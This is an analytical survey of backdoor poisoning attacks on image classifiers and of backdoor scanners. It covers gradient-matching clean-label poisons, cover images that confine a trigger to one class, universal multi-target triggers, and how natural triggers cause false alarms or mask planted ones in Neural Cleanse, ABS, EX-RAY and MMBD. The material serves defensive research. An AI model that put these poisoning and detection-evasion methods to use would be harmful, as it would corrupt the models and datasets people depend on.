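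Their own attack, also called Sleeper Agent, averaged 80.5 percent on the same pairs of classes. It uses gradient matching, which focuses on how an image changes the network during training. The attacker would like the victim to train on triggered source images with the target label, but cannot change labels. The attack therefore alters target images so that training on them adjusts the parameters in nearly the same direction. It minimises

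$$1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \rVert}$$

where $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the parameter change that the altered images call for and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the one the attacker wants. The expression is 0 when the two point the same way. The altered images do not need to land near the source class in feature space, and they do not even need to come from the target class. When Souri and colleagues altered images from all ten classes, the ASR was lower but still 42 percent, compared with 85 percent for target images alone.

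Souri and colleagues say that the attack's success "depends greatly on the choice of source and target classes". They note that very large objects in some classes can dominate an image even when it contains the trigger, which would make those source classes hard to attack regardless of the target. They do not publish results for individual pairs, but their standard errors indicate how much the attack varied. In one experiment, 24 runs with random class pairs and random patches averaged 82 percent success with a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs ($5.8 \times \sqrt{24}$). Elsewhere they report an average of 85 percent even though most trials exceeded 95 percent, so a minority must have done much worse.

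Each run used a new class pair and new random settings, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the classes from chance. Souri and colleagues also say the earlier feature-collision attack works only on hand-picked pairs, which is hard to reconcile with its nearly identical results on random pairs.

### Sunglasses as a trigger

Repeated runs on the same pair make it possible to tell the two apart. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested five random pairs of people in a face-recognition system, with ten runs for each pair. The trigger was a real pair of sunglasses. The simplest attack added correctly labelled photos of the target person wearing the sunglasses. Others used gradient matching to alter ordinary photos of the target, with a pixel limit of 8 or 16. The table gives the average ASR when 10 percent of the target's photos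 were poisoned.

| Source and target person | Sunglasses photos added | Gradient matching, limit 8 | Gradient matching, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 81.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 to 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| 4 to 3 | 0.0% | 48.9% | 98.6% |
| 6 to 8 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 98.3% |
| 9 to 5 | 0.0% | 51.4% | 97.8% |

The pair 1 to 7 stands out because, even without any poisoned photos, the network identified person 1 in sunglasses as person 7 in 26 percent of cases. Dao and colleagues think the cause was person 7's eyeglasses, which resembled the sunglasses in shape and texture. When they removed the training photos with the strongest trigger-like features, the ASR fell drastically. The attack therefore benefited from the trigger's resemblance to the target class, and the two people's faces may have looked nothing alike.

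The differences in the third column are too large to be explained by chance, so the choice of people clearly mattered at this strength, even if the unusual pair is excluded. The five averages have a standard deviation of 37 points, while repeated runs on one pair typically varied by about 14. Each average covers ten runs, so chance should shift it by only four or five points. At the higher limit, all five pairs were within about two points of one another.

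The researchers also tried to make a classifier label cats with a tennis ball as one of five other animals. With a pixel limit of 16 and 10 percent of the target class poisoned, gradient matching had an ASR of 36 percent for tapir, 24 percent for sea lion, 18 percent for both kangaroo and fox, and 10 percent for mongoose. These results don't suggest that similarity helps, since a tapir looks less like a cat than a fox does. They don't show that it hurts either, because tapir fell to fourth when 5 percent was poisoned. Feature collision had an ASR of at most 1 percent for all five animals.

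### Similarity, difficulty or chance?

The difficulty of the target images is the best-supported explanation because researchers have changed it directly while keeping the target class the same. Turner and colleagues made images harder to recognise, Nguyen and colleagues selected harder ones, and both raised the ASR. It is less certain that difficulty explains the gaps between classes. Testing this would require measuring how hard each class is to recognise and checking whether this predicts the ASR. The GTSRB and CIFAR-100 gaps could also come from triggers that happen to resemble some targets, as the sunglasses did.

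Similarity between source and target is the explanation with the weakest support. The dog pairs, the most direct test, were no easier or harder to attack than unrelated pairs, even though feature collision is the method that should depend most on distance. Distant targets have a small advantage in relabelled multi-target attacks, but there is no clear equivalent when labels are left correct. Chance makes single runs unreliable, but the repeated face experiments show that chance does not fully explain the results.

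Difficulty and similarity are also hard to separate, because a class with close neighbours tends to contain more ambiguous images. Some cats in CIFAR-10 look a lot like dogs, and those images should be good ones to poison. "Cat" might then be an easy target because the dataset contains dogs, even if the attacker wants trucks to be classified as cats. An experimenter could test this by planting a clean-label backdoor with "cat" as the target and measuring the ASR separately for triggered dogs and triggered trucks. After correcting for ordinary mistakes, the two rates should be about the same if only the difficulty of the cat images matters, and should differ if similarity to the source matters as well.

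## Does a backdoor spread to classes that resemble the poisoned one?

An attacker who poisons images of only one class may create a trigger that also works on other classes. Suppose a training set contains automobiles with a trigger, labelled "truck". A network can fit those labels by learning that the trigger on an automobile means "truck", or by learning that the trigger alone means "truck". Without any triggered frogs or ships in the training data, both rules fit equally well. Researchers have to test the trigger on the other classes to find out which rule the network has learned.

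### Collateral damage on CIFAR-10

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) tested this in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, with automobile as the source class and truck as the target. For each of two faint triggers, they trained 25 ResNet-20 networks on the 50,000 clean training images plus 1,000 automobile images that contained the trigger and were labelled "truck". One trigger changed four randomly chosen pixels, and the other added an invisible chessboard pattern to the whole image. The average attack success rate on automobiles was 97.8 percent for the pixel trigger and 97.4 percent for the chessboard.

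For each network, they then added the trigger to the 1,000 test images of each of the eight classes other than automobile and truck. The class collateral damage rate is their term for the share of a class's triggered images that the network labelled "truck". Eight classes and 25 networks give 200 rates per trigger, which the researchers published as histograms. Many of the networks labelled large numbers of triggered images from unpoisoned classes "truck". The rate sometimes exceeded 88.4 percent, not far below the ASR on automobiles.

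Xiang and colleagues explain this by saying that some classes share patterns with automobiles, so an attack on automobiles affects them too. This is plausible, but the published data do not test it. The histograms combine all eight classes without showing which ones had high rates, and the researchers did not measure how similar each class was to automobiles. Another problem is that automobiles, the source class, resemble trucks, the target class, so a class that resembles one will often resemble the other. A triggered ship might be classified as a truck because it shares features with automobiles, or because the network already placed ships fairly close to trucks.

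A backdoor could also spread unevenly if its trigger had the same effect on every image. Suppose the trigger always adds 10 points to the network's score for "truck". The made-up gaps below show how far a typical image's "truck" score falls below the score for its true class.

| True class | Gap before the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 8 | Truck |
| Ship | 9 | Truck |
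| Frog | 14 | Frog |

Here the trigger spreads to ships but not to frogs because only each class's distance from the target matters. The network has learned nothing that connects the trigger with automobiles. If the attacker had poisoned frogs instead, training would have had to make the trigger worth more than 14 points, and the trigger would then have worked on all three classes. By this reasoning, a backdoor between distant classes should spread more widely than one between similar classes.

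Testing a dissimilar source and target, such as cat and truck, would help distinguish the two explanations. Dog images with the trigger should be classified as "truck" more often than automobile images with the trigger if resemblance to the source drives the spread, and less often if closeness to the target does.

### A trigger that works on almost anything

There is better evidence for a general effect of the trigger. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted a box onto 200 images from one class of GTSRB traffic signs, 0.5 percent of the training set, and relabelled them as class 0. Averaged over five runs, the network assigned 99.6 percent of triggered images from the poisoned class to class 0, but also 54.6 percent of triggered images from all classes together.

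The researchers also put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the sign classes, and the network assigned 98.7 percent of them to class 0. Similarity to the poisoned sign cannot easily explain this, so the network must have learned to treat the trigger itself as strong evidence for class 0. Real signs with the trigger were less likely to be assigned to class 0, presumably because their own features were evidence for their true class.

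Tang and colleagues then poisoned more images, taking either all of them from one class or 200 from each of several classes. The table shows the share of triggered images, across all classes, that were classified as class 0.

| Poisoned images | From one class | From several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
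| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

Part of the difference is automatic, because these rates include the poisoned classes. If all 43 classes were the same size, this would account for about 7 of the 29 percentage points in the last row. The rest suggests that a backdoor spreads more when the poisoned images come from a wider variety of classes. When the box appears on ten different signs, no single sign's features can explain the label, so the network learns to ignore the rest of the picture.

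When all the poisoned images come from one class, the network seems to tie the trigger partly to that class, so similarity to that class could affect how well the trigger works on others. The published averages cannot confirm this because they don't show results for each class. An average rate of 54.6 percent could mean that the trigger works on about half the images of every sign, or on nearly all images of half the signs.

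### Confining a backdoor to one class

To stop the spread, an attacker has to train the network not to rely on the trigger alone. Researchers do this with cover images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. A network that classifies every image with the trigger as a truck will have a high loss on a ship image that carries the trigger and is labelled "ship". Training then pushes the network towards a rule that requires both the trigger and the features of the source class. Xiang and colleagues suggested the same method for limiting collateral damage.

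Similar classes should be the hardest to keep apart in this way. Suppose the source class is cat and the target is truck. Let $a$ measure how much an image looks like a cat, with a typical value of 1 for cats, 0.7 for dogs and 0 for ships. Let $b$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The network answers "truck" when

$$a + b > c$$

With a threshold of $c = 1.5$, a typical triggered cat scores 2 and is classified as "truck", while an ordinary cat and a triggered ship each score 1 and keep their labels. But a triggered dog scores 1.7, so it is also classified as "truck". Adding more ships as cover images would not help, because the rule already classifies them correctly. Cover images of dogs could raise the threshold to 1.85, so a typical triggered dog would keep its label. The trigger would then fail on any cat with $a$ below 0.85, such as one that is partly hidden or photographed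 from an odd angle.

The attacker therefore cannot reduce leakage to similar classes without also reducing success on the source class. This trade-off may be less severe in a real network, which can use many features to tell cats from dogs. But it cannot disappear entirely, because if the network mistakes a dog with the trigger for a cat, it will probably classify the image as "truck". The attacker can avoid the problem by giving similar source classes the same target, as in the multi-target attacks described earlier.

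*CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier source-specific attacks struggled to combine a high ASR on the source class with low leakage to other classes. Cover images worked well for Tang and colleagues, however. Triggered images from one source class made up 2 percent of their training set, and they added cover images equal to 0.1 percent, or about 40 images. The network then misclassified 12.1 percent of triggered images from other classes, while the ASR on the source class was still 97.0 percent. Without cover images, a similar number of poisoned images had produced an overall misclassification rate of around 60 percent for triggered images.

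Leakage fell to 4.8 percent when cover images reached 0.6 percent of the training set, and hardly changed after that. The remaining leakage might come from signs that look like the source sign. For example, GTSRB has several speed-limit signs that differ only in the number. If the classes were equal in size, an average of 4.7 percent over 41 classes could mean that every class leaks a little, or that two classes leak almost completely and the others do not leak. Separate rates for each class would distinguish these cases.

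Cover images can also work for face recognition. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a backdoor that makes a network identify one person, the source, as another when the source wears sunglasses. The cover images were correctly labelled photos of someone else in the same sunglasses. With ten cover images, the ASR was 97.2 percent for the source and 1.7 percent for non-source people.

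### Spread between target classes

Poisoning can also spread from one target class to another. The best-known evidence comes from *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), which aimed to create a backdoor that could make a classifier assign any image to any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Each target class has its own trigger, so the attacker controls which wrong class the model predicts by choosing which trigger to add.

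Each of their triggers is a grid of 30 black or white squares that covers 3.8 percent of the image. To design the triggers, the researchers ran 25 images of each class through a network others had trained, then reduced its feature space to the 30 directions that best separated the classes. Each square corresponds to one direction, and its colour depends on whether the class's average position along that direction is above the average for all classes. Similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, therefore tend to have triggers that match in most squares.

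For comparison, the researchers gave each class a grid of randomly coloured squares. The next table shows the ASR for a ResNet-18, averaged over all 1,000 target classes.

| Poisoned images | Per target class | Triggers based on class features | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |

Two images are too few for the network to memorise an unrelated pattern for each class. When the triggers share squares, an image relabelled as one breed of dog also helps the network learn the triggers for other breeds.

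To measure this transfer directly, Schneider and colleagues poisoned just one image in each of 100 target classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number increased, the attack success rate (ASR) on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to more than 70 percent. With random triggers, poisoning the other classes had no effect on the ASR of the 100.

The experiment shows that poisoning many classes helps the attacker reach others, but not that it helps most with similar ones. The researchers did not sort the classes by similarity or test the effect of poisoning a single class. The triggers also make broad transfer possible, because a network that has learned what each of the 30 squares means can interpret a new combination, even for a class unlike the heavily poisoned ones.

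Another result supports this broader explanation. The researchers reduced the number of heavily poisoned classes from 900 to 100 while keeping the total at 4,600 poisoned images. This should have left many of the observed classes without a close neighbour among the poisoned ones, yet their ASR fell only from 72.8 to 67.7 percent. However, each heavily poisoned class now had about 45 poisoned images instead of 5, which may have made up for the loss of neighbours.

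### Modelling the relations between classes as a graph

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, extended this work with triggers that are much harder to see. They represented the 1,000 classes as a graph, in which each class is a point and lines connect similar classes. Each class has a code of 50 binary digits, produced by the method of Schneider and colleagues. Two classes are connected if their codes differ in fewer than $t$ digits, and the weight of the connection is

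$$w_{ij} = 0.1^{\,d_{ij}/t}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of digits in which the two codes differ. Classes with more similar codes therefore have stronger connections. The researchers then trained a graph convolutional network, a type of network that combines information from connected points, to produce a faint pattern for each class. It learned to make an existing image classifier give the target answer while keeping the change to the image small.

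With two poisoned images per target class, the attack success rate was 72.0 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for a version of the earlier attack that blends its pattern into the whole image. The earlier attack's original patch version reached 80.1 percent with the same number of images, so the new attack's main improvement was a less visible trigger.

Lin and colleagues also varied $t$ to see whether the connections mattered. The table gives the ASR at three levels of trigger visibility, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for fainter triggers.

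| Connections between classes | PSNR 26 | PSNR 30 | PSNR 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($t = 0$) | 83.9% | 15.1% | 1.1% |
| Only very similar codes ($t = 5$) | 93.1% | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| Less similar codes too ($t = 10$) | 82.9% | 77.6% | 72.0% |

The paper's caption gives a poisoning rate of 0.062 percent for this test, but the same 91.3 percent result appears elsewhere with a rate of 0.62 percent, or eight images per class. The caption's figure is probably a misprint.

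Connecting similar classes made a large difference for faint triggers and a small one for more visible triggers. The researchers attribute the drop at $t = 10$ to interference between too many connected triggers. Raising $t$ adds less similar neighbours but also strengthens the existing connections, so it is hard to tell how much similarity itself helps. For example, the weight for codes that differ in four digits rises from 0.16 at $t = 5$ to 0.40 at $t = 10$. A graph with the same number of connections between randomly chosen classes would be a better comparison.

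The connections also change the triggers, and triggers made without them may be worse even before anyone uses them for poisoning. Isolating the backdoor's spread would require keeping the triggers fixed and varying only which classes are poisoned, as Schneider and colleagues did.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was only 23.3 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.16 percent, even though each target had about eight poisoned images instead of two. Lin and colleagues think ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. The result fits the idea of transfer between classes, but CIFAR-10's much smaller images could also explain it.

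### Precision and tracing the attack

Sharing trigger features between similar target classes can make it harder for the attacker to target each class separately. If two classes have the same code, their triggers are identical and can't indicate which class the attacker wants. Schneider and colleagues say their attack levelled off below 100 percent, while the random triggers reached it, because 30 squares were too few to distinguish all 1,000 classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, half of the classes had an ASR of at least 98 percent, but the worst had zero. Lin and colleagues found that lengthening the code from 40 to 60 digits raised the average ASR from 83.8 to 95.3 percent.

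If a backdoor spreads between source classes, an attacker who wants the trigger to work on every class may achieve much of that by poisoning only one. For an attacker interested in a single source class, the spread makes accidental discovery more likely, because someone might notice that many unrelated images with the same pattern are all classified as trucks.

A defender may want to know which classes an attack involves because, as Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, a user with no replacement for the poisoned network might still trust its decisions on the other classes. The classes involved are harder to identify when there is collateral damage, meaning that the trigger also works on classes nobody poisoned. The detector in the earlier CIFAR-10 study uses trigger inversion on every ordered pair of classes.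 In 2 of the 25 networks with the chessboard trigger, it identified the correct target but the wrong source because of collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues chose to name only one source class per network, since a single-source attack with collateral damage can look much like an attack on several sources.

For a user deciding which answers to trust, the trigger's effect matters more than the attacker's intention. If the network classifies a ship with the trigger as a truck, that is a problem even if the attacker poisoned no ships. The user could add the recovered pattern to clean images of every class and count how many change label. Knowing the intended source class is more useful for finding the poisoned training images.

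A backdoor can also be easier to detect when it spreads to many classes. By default, Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes a network assign images of all classes to one target class. In the CIFAR-10 study, it detected all 25 networks in which the attacker had poisoned nine source classes. When only automobiles were poisoned, it detected 36 percent of the networks with the pixel trigger and 16 percent of those with the chessboard trigger, so the backdoor usually didn't spread widely enough to reveal the attack. When Tang and colleagues used cover images to limit the spread, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 89 of 1,376 networks.

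Because a backdoor can spread between target classes, checking only the images labelled with an important class may not protect that class. In the transfer experiment, one poisoned image in a class was enough to produce an ASR of about 70 percent when other classes were heavily poisoned. A defender would have to find that image among more than a thousand. Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting one class requires protecting the whole dataset, but they did not test target classes with no poisoned images, so it is unclear whether removing that one image would protect the class.

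## Why can a clean model look backdoored?

A defender often receives a trained network without its training images, so a backdoor scanner can inspect only the network and perhaps a few clean images per class. Because planted triggers are usually small patterns, many scanners flag a network if an unusually small pattern can change its answers. But some unpoisoned networks have such patterns too, often because two of their classes are very similar.

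### The outlier test

Many later backdoor scanners are based on Neural Cleanse, which was released in 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes its steps. The scanner treats each class in turn as a possible target and uses trigger inversion to find the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images from the other classes to it. If one class's pattern is far smaller than the rest, the scanner reports that class as the attacker's target.

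To decide what counts as far below, the scanner takes the median of the sizes and works out how far each size is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of the smallest size is

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\text{median} - \text{smallest size}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Neural Cleanse flags a network when the index is above 2. For normally distributed sizes, an index of 2 means about two standard deviations below the median, because multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives roughly the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse uses medians because one extreme value, such as the size of a planted trigger, hardly changes them.

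The table applies the test to three ten-class networks with invented pattern sizes.

| Network | Pattern sizes | Median | MAD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 12, 50, 52, 56, 59, 61, 64, 66, 70, 75 | 60 | 7 | 4.6 |
| No backdoor, one natural trigger | 32, 50, 52, 56, 59, 61, 64, 66, 70, 75 | 60 | 7 | 2.7 |
| Planted backdoor, four natural triggers | 12, 22, 28, 35, 40, 61, 64, 66, 70, 75 | 50.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |

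In the first network, the distances from the median are 48, 10, 8, 4, 1, 1, 4, 6, 10 and 15, and their median, the MAD, is 7. The index is $48 / (1.4826 \times 7)$, or 4.6, so the scanner correctly raises an alarm. The second network is clean, but one class has a natural trigger of size 32, so the scanner raises a false alarm. The third network contains the same planted trigger as the first, but four natural triggers lower the median and more than double the MAD, so the scanner misses the planted one.

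### How the number of classes affects the test

The probability that a network with an index above 2 contains a backdoor depends partly on how common backdoors are and how many classes the scanner tests. *BELT* (2023) puts this probability above 95 percent, which the statistics do not support. The 95 percent is how often a single value from a normal distribution falls within about two standard deviations of the mean.

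A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below the mean about 2.3 percent of the time. If the sizes for different classes were independent, the chance that at least one of ten clean classes would fall that low is $1 - 0.977^{10}$, or about 21 percent. The chance rises to about 60 percent with 40 classes and about 90 percent with 100.

Measured false-alarm rates are also high, though they don't closely match this calculation. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) ran Neural Cleanse on clean networks for three datasets. It raised false alarms in 28 percent of trials on CIFAR-10, 38 percent on the 43 classes of GTSRB, and 90 percent on 40 classes from TinyImageNet. The last two have almost the same number of classes, so something else about the data or the networks must also matter.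 *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also reports that a threshold of 2 sometimes produces very high false-alarm rates.

The test fails differently when there are very few classes. With two, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it. The index is always $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, so the scanner never raises an alarm, even if one trigger is a hundred times smaller than the other. With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes. If the sizes of three clean classes are drawn uniformly at random from some range, one gap is often much larger than the other, and the index exceeds 2 about a quarter of the time.

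### Natural triggers between similar classes

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes a network assign images from every other class to one target class. A single pair of similar classes should not usually cause a false alarm, because a patch that makes the network classify dogs as cats may not affect ships. However, a class with strong, simple features can cause one. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a CIFAR-10 trigger that resembled an airplane, and the network classified images containing it as airplanes.

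To find a source-specific backdoor, a scanner usually has to test each source class separately. Neural Cleanse doesn't do this by default, which is why it missed most of the automobile-to-truck backdoors in the last section. But testing every ordered pair of classes takes 90 searches on CIFAR-10, and for any pair of similar classes, the search can find a small pattern even in a model that was never poisoned, as Tao and colleagues found for cat and dog.

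*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) applied an outlier test to class pairs, using a much stricter threshold equivalent to about 4.7 on the Neural Cleanse scale. The test detected every backdoored pair in most of the attacks. In one network, though, the search found small triggers from two source classes to the same target. The researchers kept one as the planted backdoor and discarded the other as an "intrinsic backdoor pattern", their term for a natural trigger.

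Attacks on single images show how much the pairing of original and target class can matter in a clean network. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took 500 random CIFAR-10 test images and tried to make three networks assign each one to each of the nine other classes by changing a single pixel. The search used only the networks' output probabilities. It kept 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and repeatedly combined and replaced them to raise the probability of the target class.

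On one of the networks, a VGG-16, these attempts succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, and the rate varied greatly between pairs. The program could easily make the network classify dogs as cats but hardly ever as ships. This fits the idea that similar classes are closer together, but ship was also the hardest class to reach from any source in this network, so some of the difference between cat and ship may come from the target class alone.

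The vulnerable pairs stood out mainly when the program could change a pixel on the object, and were not clearly different from other pairs when it could change only the background. A pixel on a dog's face, unlike a pixel of grass, probably affects features that help the network tell dogs from cats. The experiment does not show that these networks had natural triggers, because the program made a separate change to each image instead of applying a shared pattern.

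### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

The largest test of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, the organisers gave research teams a mix of clean and backdoored networks to tell apart. The training set for round 2 contained 552 of each, built with 22 architectures. Each network classified between 5 and 25 kinds of artificial traffic sign, which the organisers pasted onto photographs of streets. The triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram filters.

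Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *EX-RAY* that up to 40 percent of the clean round 2 networks had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In clean network 123, for example, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, the other scanner that Tao and colleagues used to measure class distance, found a small patch that made the network classify the first sign as the second, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported the network as backdoored.

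This can happen with ordinary photographs too. Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet network classify 78 percent of hummingbird images as juncos, a kind of small songbird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. Any network has to respond to such features to tell the two birds apart, so the problem would have been hard to avoid.

A stricter size limit would exclude many natural triggers, but also large planted ones. The planted polygons in round 2 covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues had ABS search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks, and with a limit of 900 pixels it still raised 218.

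### How EX-RAY separates natural from planted triggers

EX-RAY checks what a trigger changes inside the network. A natural trigger that makes the model mistake one blue octagonal sign for another should change the features that distinguish the two signs, such as the central symbol, while a planted purple polygon should mostly change features unrelated to that difference. EX-RAY needs a scanner such as ABS to supply a trigger that sends images of a victim class $V$ to a target class $T$.

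In the first step, EX-RAY looks for the features that distinguish the two classes. It takes clean images from both and records what the network computes for them at a late layer. It then looks for the smallest set of features whose values, when swapped between the two classes, also swap the network's answers. If $g$ is the part of the network up to this layer and $h$ is the rest, the set $M$ has to satisfy

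$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_V) + M\cdot g(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(x_T) + M\cdot g(x_V)\big) = V$$

Here $x_V$ and $x_T$ are images of the two classes. Each entry of $M$ ranges from 0 (keep the feature) to 1 (replace it), like the mask entries in trigger inversion. The search starts with every entry at 1, which swaps all the features and so must swap the predictions. It then reduces as many entries as it can.

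The second step repeats the search with victim images and copies of the same images that contain the trigger. This gives a second set, showing which features the trigger uses to change the answer. Finally, EX-RAY compares the sets $M_1$ and $M_2$ and treats the trigger as natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \times \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five features and the two classes differ in the first two, so $M_1 = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0)$. A trigger with $M_2 = (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0.2, 0)$ has an overlap of 1.6, or 89 percent of the smaller total. One with $M_2 = (0.1, 0, 0, 1, 0.9)$ has an overlap of 0.1, or 6 percent. EX-RAY would treat the first as natural and the second as planted at any threshold between these values.

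Two sets can have little in common by chance, because the search is partly random and uses few images. EX-RAY therefore also checks whether each set works in place of the other. It treats the trigger as natural if all the swaps work, including, for example, swapping the features in $M_1$ to return triggered images to the victim class. It considers a network clean if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

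The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a model's answer by suppressing features that identify the victim class, without adding any from the target class. Copying features only from target images to victim images would miss these suppressed features. In round 2, two versions of EX-RAY that checked only one direction were less accurate than the full version.

The next table shows Liu and colleagues' results from adding EX-RAY to existing scanners. The backdoored networks all had polygon triggers, and the researchers deliberately used generous size limits, which produce many natural triggers.

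| Scanner and round | Detected by scanner | Detected with EX-RAY | False alarms by scanner | False alarms with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| ABS, round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| ABS, round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 180 of 252 | 127 | 332 of 552 | 73 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms but made the scanners miss more backdoors. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common backdoors are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 networks contain one. At the round 2 rates, ABS alone would detect 92 of them and raise about 3,900 false alarms, so about one alarm in 43 would be correct. With EX-RAY, ABS would detect 72 and raise about 340 false alarms, so about one alarm in six would be correct.

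In round 2, a test based on straight-line distance in feature space left 93 false alarms and detected 188 backdoors, both worse than EX-RAY's results. In one comparison, triggered images were 0.59 units from the target class in a backdoored network and 0.74 units away in clean network 123, although one would expect a natural trigger to move victim images closer to the target class than a planted one does. Straight-line distance gives equal weight to every feature, including those that do not help to separate the two classes.

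Class similarity can still cause EX-RAY to fail. Liu and colleagues describe a clean network in which two signs were so alike that an arbitrary-looking pattern could make the network classify one as the other. The pattern did not resemble the real difference between the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In another case, the main difference between the victim and target signs was a white border versus a red one, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified it as a natural trigger and missed the backdoor.

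The researchers also tested CIFAR-10 backdoors with large triggers, such as a combination of a car and an airplane that made the network classify images as "bird". To find such large triggers, they allowed ABS to use patterns of up to 600 pixels, more than half the image. ABS then flagged all 20 clean networks as well as the five backdoored ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to four and still detected all five backdoors. One natural trigger for "dog" contained many dog features, whereas a pattern for "bird" recovered from a backdoored network had wheels, which birds do not have.

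### Classes that are too easy to recognise

A clean class can also look suspicious because it is very different from all the others. This mainly affects scanners that measure how confident a network can become. One of these, MMBD, searches for an input that maximises each possible target class's margin, the gap between the network's score for that class and its highest score for any other. It needs no clean images and does not assume that the trigger is a patch. A planted trigger usually makes an abnormally large margin possible, so MMBD flags a class whose margin is far above the rest.

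Yang and colleagues point out that a class with strong, distinctive features can have a large margin without any backdoor. This causes a false alarm in a clean network. In a backdoored network, the distinctive class may score as high as the real target, so the target no longer looks unusual. The problem is worse when the attacker has poisoned few images and the trigger has left only a weak trace.

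A linear classifier, like the toy model, scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score for a class equals the length of its weight vector. Suppose a clean class has strong features and a weight vector of length 5. The attacker's target class has weaker features, which give it a weight vector of length 3, and the backdoor adds a component of length 4 at right angles to that vector. The target's weight vector then has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so a scanner that uses only the highest score cannot tell the two classes apart.

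Yang and colleagues' solution, Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), searches only in directions at right angles to the class's own images. They assume that a clean class's weights are a combination of its training images, so nothing remains when the search excludes those directions. The clean class's highest score falls from 5 to 0. The target class's highest score falls only from 5 to 4 because the component from the backdoor remains, so the target class now stands out.

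A deep network needs an approximate version. For each class, CSO uses ten clean images to learn a mask over the features of the last convolutional layer. The mask keeps the features that the network needs to recognise the class, so that the remaining features are not enough on their own. When CSO is added to MMBD, the scanner searches for an input $z$ that maximises

$$g_t(z) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(z) - \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

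where $g_t(z)$ is the score for the possible target $t$. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is large when the features of $z$ resemble the class's own masked features, and $\lambda$ controls its weight. The researchers measure this resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, and count negative values as 0.

For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks at the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR of around 90 percent. They ran every detector five times on each network and counted a detection only if the detector also identified the correct target class. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

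| Networks | Neural Cleanse | With CSO | MMBD | With CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly passed | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets patch, all-to-one | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| BadNets patch, one source class | 94% | 90% | 66% | 96% |
| BadNets patch, one source class, with cover images | 48% | 66% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 70% | 82% | 32% | 78% |
| Slight warping of the image, one source class | 0% | 14% | 0% | 20% |

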